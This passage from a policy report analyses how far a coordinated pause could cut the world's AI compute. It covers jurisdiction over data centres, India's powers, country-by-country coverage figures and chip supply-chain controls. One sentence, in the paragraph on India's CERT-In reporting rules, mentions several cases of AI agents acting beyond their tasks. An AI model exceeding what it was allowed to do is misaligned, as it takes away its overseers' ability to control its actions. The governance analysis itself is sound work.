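In July 2025 a decision by Microsoft disrupted Nayara Energy, one of India's largest energy companies, within days. Nayara had about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it.

By 28 July Microsoft had suspended Nayara's email, Teams accounts and access to its own data, without approval from any Indian authority. According to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions and argued that Microsoft had broken its contract. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets judges protect one side of a contract until arbitrators settle the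 dispute.

The court issued notice to Microsoft that Monday. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred, according to Rediff (2025).

Nayara said the court had decided in its favour, but the judges never ruled on whether Microsoft could apply European sanctions in India. Microsoft said it was still discussing the matter with the Europeans (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*). Nayara also had to cut production at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

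The EU had influence because Microsoft does substantial business in Europe, although the EU was neither the host state nor Microsoft's home state. Any government with a large enough market could put similar pressure on a cloud company, even if that government had no claim to the data centre.

Like the dispute over the International Criminal Court's email, Microsoft's suspension of Nayara's services is a weak guide to disputes over AI chips, because it concerned one customer's accounts. The US government also had not ordered the suspension. If it had threatened Microsoft's managers with prosecution, a notice from a Delhi court would probably not have made them restore the services. The court could have fined Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, but Nayara would still have needed Microsoft's staff to reopen the accounts.

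### The Indian government's powers

To cut off a data centre's electricity, New Delhi would have to act through Grid India, the national grid operator it owns, or get help from the state governments, which own most of the local distribution companies. Andhra Pradesh could also cancel Adani's land agreements, but this would be slow. Under changes made in August 2026, the state must first give the companies 30 days to correct any breach, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag*.

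India's other powers affect a data centre's users more than they affect its chips. In June 2020 the government used the Information Technology Act to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. Indian authorities regularly order telecoms companies to suspend internet access in parts of the country. An order to close Airtel's landing station could cut off many of the Visakhapatnam data centre's foreign customers, but a training run at the data centre could continue.

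India already collects some of the information it would need for a pause. Since 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud companies to keep their customers' names, addresses, ownership and reasons for renting on record for at least five years. Norway's register has no such information about private tenants. CERT-In also requires companies to report security incidents within six hours. After several cases of AI agents acting beyond their tasks, IT ministry sources said in September 2026 that they were tightening the reporting rules, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

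India has no law written for AI shutdowns, and its plans for an AI law are behind schedule. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now justified a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). The ministry had still not published the paper on 6 December and cited developments in advanced AI models for the delay (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

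#### Foreign control and limits on AI

The government wants data centres on Indian soil but does not require Indians to own them. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. These companies must serve customers in India through an Indian reseller. The rules are stricter for Chinese investors, who since 2020 have needed government approval to invest in Indian companies.

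Indian officials have noticed that the US government can restrict access to AI. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, pointed out in July that the United States had been the most vocal opponent of regulating AI and was now regulating access to some frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

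When journalists asked in September whether India would slow its AI work, ministry sources said there was "no reason we should pause any of our research", because India was not developing frontier models. Analysts similarly told CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) that spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences were more urgent for India. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) criticised the declaration that India and other large emerging economies issued in New Delhi that month for setting no limits on frontier development. He wanted India to propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify.

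The ministry's answer was about Indian research and did not settle whether India would let Google train a frontier model in Visakhapatnam while other countries were pausing. It also suggests that India would accept limits on frontier training more easily than a cut of 90 percent or more in all AI computing, which would affect its own start-ups.

### If companies build most of the announced capacity

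Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three large announced sites in India, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 gigawatts by 2031. If companies built 4 of India's 5 gigawatts, the country would have about 1.1 percent of the 2031 total. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and smaller Indian sites might raise this to 2 percent. India would then be a significant host, but it would not have enough compute to determine whether a pause worked.

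The effect on a pause would depend on who owned the chips. The table shows two cases in which India has 2 percent of the world's AI compute.

| Share of world AI compute | American companies own 80% of India's chips | Indian companies own 80% |
|---|---|---|
| India could stop | 2% | 2% |
| The United States could stop through its companies | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Likely to keep running at first if India refused to join | 0.4% | 1.6% |

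If India joined, ownership would make little difference, because India's own order would cover every site. If India refused and American companies owned most of the chips, those companies could still switch off 1.6 of the 2 percent. Many Indians would see this as the Nayara affair on a much larger scale. The government might try to take over the sites but, as in Skien, would struggle to run Google's TPUs.

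If Indian companies owned most of the chips in India and India refused to join, most of the compute there would keep running. The owners could rent their chips to developers whose governments had shut down data centres at home, and the plan to sell IndiaAI computing abroad would give them experience in finding such customers. Other governments could forbid their companies to rent compute in India but would struggle to detect rentals through intermediaries. New US licence requirements would have little effect on chips already in India.

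American ownership looks more likely than Indian ownership until about 2030. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have customers around the world, while companies in the IndiaAI scheme have struggled to rent out the chips they already have. Reliance could change this if it fills its Jamnagar site with chips it owns, since the site may eventually be three times as large as Google's.

India would have more bargaining power if Indian companies owned the data centres, and it might ask for an exemption for its start-ups in return for joining a pause. Exempting today's IndiaAI chips would have almost no effect on a pause, but exempting all of India's compute in 2031 would use up a fifth of the compute that could keep running under a 90 percent cut. Other countries would probably ask for the same treatment.

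## Which countries must join for a pause to cover 90 percent of AI compute

In the Gulf, Malaysia, the Nordic countries and India, the host state can stop any data centre on its territory by cutting the power. A foreign government has to work through a company, and its chances of success vary widely. The table covers the case where a foreign government orders the chips turned off and the host state wants them to keep running.

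| AI chips | Foreign government's best route | Would the chips stay off? | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's in the UAE | US order to Microsoft | Yes, unless Abu Dhabi seized the machines | Medium |
| G42's at Stargate UAE | US order to Oracle and OpenAI, the operators | Only until G42 replaced them | Medium |
| American cloud companies' in Malaysia | US order to the parent companies | Probably | Fairly high |
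| Local and Singaporean companies' in Malaysia | US threat to withhold new chips | In some cases | Low |
| Google's in Skien, Norway | US order to Google | Yes | High |
| Nscale's in Narvik, Norway | British order to Nscale, or US order to its tenant, Microsoft | Probably | Medium |
| Google's in Visakhapatnam, India, from about 2028 | US order to Google | Yes | Fairly high |
| IndiaAI companies' | US threat to withhold new chips | No | Fairly high |
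| Alibaba's in Germany | Chinese order to Alibaba | Probably | Medium |
| Nscale's in Indonesia, rented by Tencent | British order to Nscale | Probably | Low |

A foreign government's order works best where one company owns the chips, runs them and controls the software they need, as Google does in Skien, Norway, and worst where that government can only threaten to withhold future chips.

That threat has some force in normal times. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips were falling as the new US rules took effect. The head of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres with capacity to rent were "trying to broker it into the US". The threat would have less force during a pause, because American customers could not rent the chips anyway.

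Governments also need to know who rents the chips. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance used Nscale's chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for its American share listing did not directly mention ByteDance. To check that ByteDance had stopped using the chips, other governments would need to know that it owned Spring.

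### Counting by location

Coverage is the share of the world's AI compute that the countries in a pause can order shut down with a good chance of success. The coverage figures below are this report's own calculations from published estimates, so they are no more reliable than those estimates.

The United States hosts about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent. If only these two governments joined, and each acted only on its own territory, a pause would cover about 82 percent. To reach 90 percent, countries that host about 44 percent of the remaining compute would also have to join.

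| Host | Share of world AI compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom | About 5% | Europe 2031's estimate |
| Malaysia | 1–3% | The Nusajaya campus, and an upper limit based on Johor's electrical capacity |
| United Arab Emirates | About 0.4% | Stargate UAE's first phase, if it opens on time |
| India | About 0.4% | A guess based on electrical capacity |
| All other hosts | 9–11% | Remainder |

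Europe, Malaysia, the UAE and India would add between 7 and 9 points, bringing coverage to between 89 and 91 percent. The resulting group is close to the smallest that can be identified from current evidence as reaching 90 percent. It would need a few more hosts, such as Japan, Canada or Singapore, to be safely above that threshold. South Korea and Australia would add little today, since neither has a major AI site publicly known to be running.

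The 5 percent figure for Europe is the weakest part of this sum. Europe 2031 puts most of Europe's AI compute in the Nordic countries, which would give them more than 2.5 percent of the world total. Published chip counts for the Nordic countries add up to less than 1 percent, and most of that is in unfinished buildings. Either companies have many unannounced chips there, or the 5 percent figure is too high.

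"Europe" also stands for some 30 governments, although a few of them host most of the chips. The Oxford census found AI chips in 31 countries besides the United States and China. If these countries had equal shares of the 18 percent, 14 of them would have to join. If the shares were very unequal, with the second country holding half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the top three would together hold 8.2 percent, which would be enough. These simple assumptions give only a rough estimate, but the true number is probably between 3 and 14.

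Epoch AI's customs data may narrow this range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the data show which countries compute ends up in, though smuggled chips distort the figures.

#### The hosts of 2031

The list of necessary countries will change as companies build new data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled how profitable a new data centre would be in different countries, and found that profitability depends most on how long it takes to get the site running. The United States and the UAE rank highest. They calculate that with a one-year delay, the United States would fall behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

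Europe 2031 expects the United States to have a little under 70 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031 and China about 15 percent, measured in gigawatts. Together they would have about 84 percent, so other hosts would have to supply 6 points. The five countries below could do it, if companies built everything they have announced:

| Host | Expected or announced gigawatts | Share of 370 GW worldwide |
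|---|---|---|
| France | 7.8 | 2.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.0 | 1.4% |
| India | 5.0 | 1.4% |
| South Korea | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| Total | 25.4 | 6.9% |

France's figure is 37 percent of the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for Europe. Companies will certainly cancel or delay some of these projects, so a pause agreement for the 2030s should start with a longer list of countries than the table gives. The table is more useful for deciding which governments to approach early. For example, it includes South Korea, even though the country hosts very little AI compute now.

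### Adding American operators abroad

The US government can also give orders to American companies that run data centres in other countries. If f is the share of compute outside the United States and China that American companies operate, then:

coverage = 72 + 10 + 18 × f

Coverage passes 90 percent when f is above 8 ÷ 18, or about 0.44. Richardson and colleagues provide the only broad evidence on f. American companies operated 48 percent of the data centre investment in their sample, which gives coverage of 90.6 percent. Among projects that mentioned AI, the American share was 56 percent, which gives coverage of 92.1 percent.

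On these figures, the United States and China could cover 90 percent of the world's AI compute without any other government's agreement. But at f = 0.48, coverage is only 0.6 points above the target. That was about 280,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, half the estimate for the Nusajaya campus.

The data used to estimate f are more than two years old and don't identify the operator for a quarter of the AI investment. If American companies ran all the projects with unknown operators, f would be 0.81 and coverage would be 96.6 percent. If the boom in Asian and European cloud companies has since reduced f to 0.4, coverage is 89.2 percent. A pause that relied only on American operators could therefore plausibly reach 90 percent, but it could also easily miss it.

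The best plan is to base jurisdiction on both location and corporate nationality. If Europe, Malaysia, the UAE and India joined, location alone would cover about 90 percent of AI compute. American companies would operate roughly 56 percent of the remaining 10 percent, which would raise the total to between 95 and 96 percent. The pause would still cover 90 percent if one of the larger hosts dropped out or if f were much lower than expected.

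### If China or the United States stays out

Without the United States, no group of countries comes close to covering 90 percent of AI compute. If every other government joined, they would cover 28 percent by location. They could add very little by claiming jurisdiction over chips their companies own abroad, because American companies own nearly all the chips in the United States.

A pause without China could cover about 90 percent of AI compute, but only if every other host country joined. The United States alone would cover about 82 percent if it claimed jurisdiction over both the compute on its territory and its companies' compute abroad.

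China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, which gives it something close to a veto over a 90 percent pause. No other country except the United States has one. If Malaysia refused and everyone else joined, coverage would be at least 97 percent. China could use its near-veto to demand concessions, such as an end to US export controls on chips. The United States could reply that a pause that stopped 80 percent of the world's AI compute would still be worth having, but China would then have about half of the compute still running.

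Whether a pause could cover 90 percent of AI compute without China depends on how compute is measured. According to Europe 2031, China has 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts, so a pause without it could cover at most 88.5 percent. In H100-equivalents, Europe 2031 puts China's share at only about 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, so the limit would be about 95 percent.

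### Testing the shares

The customs estimate is the best available, but other sources give different shares. Epoch AI's count of known AI clusters gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent in May 2025. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used 482 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset and found 77.6 and 10.8 percent. Both results use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement about the United States is not independent evidence.

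Everlyn and colleagues count the electrical capacity of all data centres, including those without AI chips. For the end of 2026, they estimate 56 gigawatts in the United States and just over 24 in China. They give about 15 for the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 for Latin America.

The table shows what each set of figures would mean for a pause. The last three columns are calculations, and the fifth assumes that American companies operate 56 percent of the compute in other host states.

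| Estimate | US | China | Other hosts | US and China, with American operators abroad | Everyone except China | Everyone except the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | 72 | 10 | 18 | 92 | 90 | 28 |
| Customs records, with smuggled chips moved to China | 72 | 12 | 16 | 93 | 88 | 28 |
| Customs records, with China at 5% | 72 | 5 | 23 | 90 | 95 | 28 |
| New compute in the first half of 2026 | 78 | 8 | 14 | 94 | 92 | 22 |
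| Known AI clusters, May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 96 | 85 | 25 |
| 482 located AI clusters | 78 | 11 | 12 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| Europe 2031's forecast for 2031, in gigawatts | 69 | 15 | 16 | 93 | 85 | 31 |
| All data centres in 2026, in gigawatts | 50 | 22 | 28 | 88 | 78 | 50 |

The row for smuggled chips uses Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. It assumes that the customs estimate includes all of them in other countries' totals. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million, China's share would be almost 16 percent, and a pause without China could cover at most 84 percent. Smuggling makes a pause slightly easier if China joins, because the Chinese government can reach the chips, and harder if China does not.

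For the first half of 2026, 何 reports only the American share of new compute, 78 percent. The table divides the other 22 percent between China and the remaining host countries in proportion to their shares of existing compute. If China received none of the new compute, the United States and China would still cover 90.3 percent of new compute at f = 0.56, but only 88.6 percent at f = 0.48.

A pause must include the United States to cover 90 percent of AI compute in any row of the table. A pause without China passes 90 percent in two rows, and only if nearly every other government joins. Federal Reserve staff treat published counts of Chinese clusters as lower limits, so the chances of reaching 90 percent without China are probably worse than the table suggests.

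The case for a pause by the United States and China alone is less secure. Such a pause would cover more than 90 percent of compute in six of the eight rows. Coverage falls just short, at 89.9 percent, if China has only 5 percent of compute, because the chips China lacks must then be in other countries. It falls well short if the measure is the electrical capacity of all data centres. That measure matters least for an AI pause because it mostly counts ordinary servers. But a pause would need many more members if governments could not tell AI chips from other machines at a distance and had to shut down whole sites.

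#### Relying on company nationality alone

Coverage can also be counted by owner alone, regardless of location. At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, Chinese companies owned about 5 percent, and everyone else owned the other 24 percent. If the US and Chinese governments relied only on jurisdiction over their own companies, other American owners, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, would have to hold at least 14 of those 24 percentage points for coverage to reach 90 percent. If the smuggled chips belong to Chinese companies, these American owners would need 12 of the remaining 22 points. Both are plausible, but Epoch AI groups too much compute under "Other" owners to confirm either.

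### Coverage and reduction

Coverage is only the upper limit on how far a pause can reduce the world's running AI compute. To cut the world total by 90 percent, members have to switch off this share of their own compute:

share to switch off = 90 ÷ coverage

| Coverage | Members' cut for a 90% world reduction | Members' cut for a 99% world reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | Impossible |
| 92% | 97.8% | Impossible |
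| 95% | 94.7% | Impossible |
| 99% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 99% |

If members held 92 percent of the world's AI compute, they could keep only 2.2 percent of their chips running and still achieve a 90 percent reduction worldwide. In mid-2026, that would have been about 900,000 H100-equivalents for all their AI-dependent hospitals, banks, power companies and armies. If the United States exempted 5 percent of the chips on its territory, which is 3.6 percent of the world's compute, the reduction would be only 88.4 percent even if members switched off everything else.

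Under Buterin's signature scheme, which allows no exemptions, the world reduction would equal the coverage of the special hardware.

A reduction of 99 percent, the upper end of Buterin's range, would be much harder to achieve. Non-members together could hold no more than 1 percent of the world's AI compute, which is about what the Nusajaya campus alone holds. Nearly every country with a large AI data centre would have to join, with no exemptions. Governments that are serious about a pause should plan for 90 percent and not rely on achieving more.

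Countries cannot reach 90 percent by pausing only the largest AI data centres. According to Liang, the 60 or so largest account for about 27 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide.

### New chips during a pause

Unless someone stopped them, factories would keep making AI chips during a pause, and non-members could buy those chips. How fast this would erode the pause depends mainly on how fast the world's stock of AI compute grows. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculated that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about six-fold in a year. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Europe 2031 puts current growth at about 2.2-fold.

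Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute when the pause begins, and this stock grows 3.3-fold in a year. Factories deliver 230 new units in that year. If a tenth of these go to non-members, the non-members gain 23 units, or 23 percent of the world's compute at the start of the pause. The table repeats this calculation for other growth rates and for a second year.

| Annual growth of the world's stock | Non-members' gain after one year | After two years |
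|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 12% of the pre-pause total | 38% |
| 2.5-fold | 15% | 53% |
| 3.3-fold | 23% | 99% |

If the pause began with a 90 percent cut, 10 of every 100 units of AI compute would still be running. At 2.5-fold annual growth, those 10 units would become 25 after one year and 63 after two, so the reduction would shrink from 90 percent to 75 and then 37 percent. At 3.3-fold annual growth, more AI compute would be running after two years than before the pause.

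A tenth is a plausible assumption, since non-members would hold between 4 and 12 percent of existing compute in a US-Chinese pause, depending on the estimate. Their share of new chips could easily be higher, because members could not use new chips and might stop buying them, leaving chip makers eager to sell to non-members. But factories that lost most of their customers would probably cut production, so total compute would grow more slowly.

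For a two-year pause, members have to control new chips almost as strictly as old ones. If the pause covered 97 of an initial 100 units of compute and members switched them all off, non-members would start with 3 units and could gain another 7 before the reduction fell below 90 percent. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, factories would make 525 new units in two years, so only 1.3 percent of them could go to non-members.

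The production and export controls that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could do this. Production limits would also prevent companies in the member states from stockpiling chips. If these companies kept buying chips and stored them, the world would come out of a two-year pause with about six times as much AI compute as before, ready to switch on within weeks, and much of the time gained by the pause would be lost.

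### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

Most of the countries that could control new chips do not have the largest stocks of existing ones. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the production of AI into 137 inputs and records which countries' companies supply each one and where the work takes place. Swiss companies, for example, are linked to nine inputs, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one input, while four are produced in Vietnam. As with data centres, Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its production gives a government control by itself.

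Taiwan's membership matters most. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the three critical parts of leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes two of them, the processors and the packaging that joins them to their memory. If Taiwan stopped deliveries to non-members, they would lose access to nearly all new advanced chips within months.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the third part, high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, memory made up about two thirds of AI chips' component costs by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024. The newest chips have much more of it, with 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300, more than twice as much as in the H200.

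South Korea would be especially important if China stayed out of the pause. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks this could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, so Huawei's output is probably between 2 and 3 percent of the world's new compute. In a year when the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold, Huawei would add about 4 percent of the pre-pause total if Taiwan and South Korea supplied only members. If a tenth of all new chips reached non-members, they would gain 15 percent of that total.

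Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 regards these machines as the main limit on how fast AI compute can grow. Refusing to sell more would do little during a pause of one or two years, because factories take a long time to install a machine and bring it into use. But the machines need constant service, which ASML could withdraw. Japanese companies supply many of the other machines and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use up every day, so Japan could affect production sooner than the Netherlands could.

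The United States might be able to control this supply without the four governments' formal agreement. The foreign direct product rule already covers nearly every advanced chip TSMC makes, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places the company within the American sphere of influence. But a pause would cost TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML a large part of their income for up to two years. Their governments could defend them as Britain and France defended their manufacturers in 1982, so it would be wiser to bring those governments into the agreement and help pay for the companies' losses.

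CNAS cites Pax Silica, an initiative through which the United States and its allies coordinate their semiconductor supply chains, as an example of such governments already working together. China is not part of it and does not recognise Taiwan as a state. A treaty that both China and Taiwan had to sign would probably fail over Taiwan's status. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a pause agreement could do the same.

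Some governments may not realise how much influence they have. A third of the 137 inputs in Liu and Turobov's study do not appear in any of the 117 policy documents they reviewed.

### Objections to a small group of members

The fewer governments join, the more a pause depends on American companies obeying orders in countries that never agreed to it. Host states might seize the sites and restart them. At f = 0.56, American operators abroad add 10 points of coverage, and reaching 90 percent requires 8 of them. Coverage would therefore stay at 90 percent or more unless hosts restarted more than a fifth of this compute, which was about 900,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Several governments would have to do this without the operators' help.

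This reply is weaker if American companies operate less compute than Richardson and colleagues' AI figure suggests. At f = 0.48, hosts would have to restart only 7 percent of the American-operated compute to bring coverage below 90 percent, and one determined government might manage that. Bringing in more hosts would protect coverage better. If the European hosts joined, coverage would rise to 94 percent, and the remaining hosts would have to restart well over half of the American-operated compute on their territory to bring it below 90 percent.

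Companies might also try to escape the pause by moving their headquarters to a country outside it. Their chips in the United States would still be covered, because they would remain under American territorial jurisdiction. The pause could lose only the companies' chips abroad, which account for 10 percentage points of coverage. If a company with a fifth of that compute left, coverage would fall from 92.1 to 90.1 percent, and if two such companies left, it would fall to 88 percent.

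A company of Microsoft's size would need months to move its headquarters, and most of its managers and engineers would still live in the United States. A pause agreement could also fix a company's nationality on the day governments signed it, so that later moves would have no effect. American tax law similarly treats some companies that move abroad as American if their old shareholders still own at least 80 percent. Investors could instead put new money into companies like Nscale and Nebius, which were never American, and over several years this would reduce f even if no company moved its headquarters.

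The most serious objection to a pause ordered only by the United States and China is that it would lack legitimacy. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) shows in a chart that these two countries largely control AI infrastructure, while people in nearly 150 countries use AI. A hospital in Kenya or a software company in Brazil could lose services it depended on without having had any say. Many governments would also suspect the two of protecting their lead, particularly if either kept its military chips running.

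Supporters of a pause can answer that people in those countries have no say now either. A few American and Chinese companies decide, without consulting Kenya or Brazil, whether to train systems that could endanger everyone. This is a strong argument for stopping dangerous training runs, but a weaker one for switching off ordinary services, which may never have endangered the people who would lose them.

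Wider membership would let members keep more compute running while still cutting the world's AI compute by 90 percent. At 92 percent coverage, they can leave only 2 percent of the world's total running, and the two largest owners would probably keep it for themselves. At 97 percent, they can leave 7 percent running, and could reserve part of it for hospitals and other essential services in every member country, including those with no AI data centres of their own. In an emergency, the United States and China could begin the pause together and let other governments join later on those terms. They would have to agree on the terms beforehand, because both would find it hard to give up scarce compute once the pause had started.
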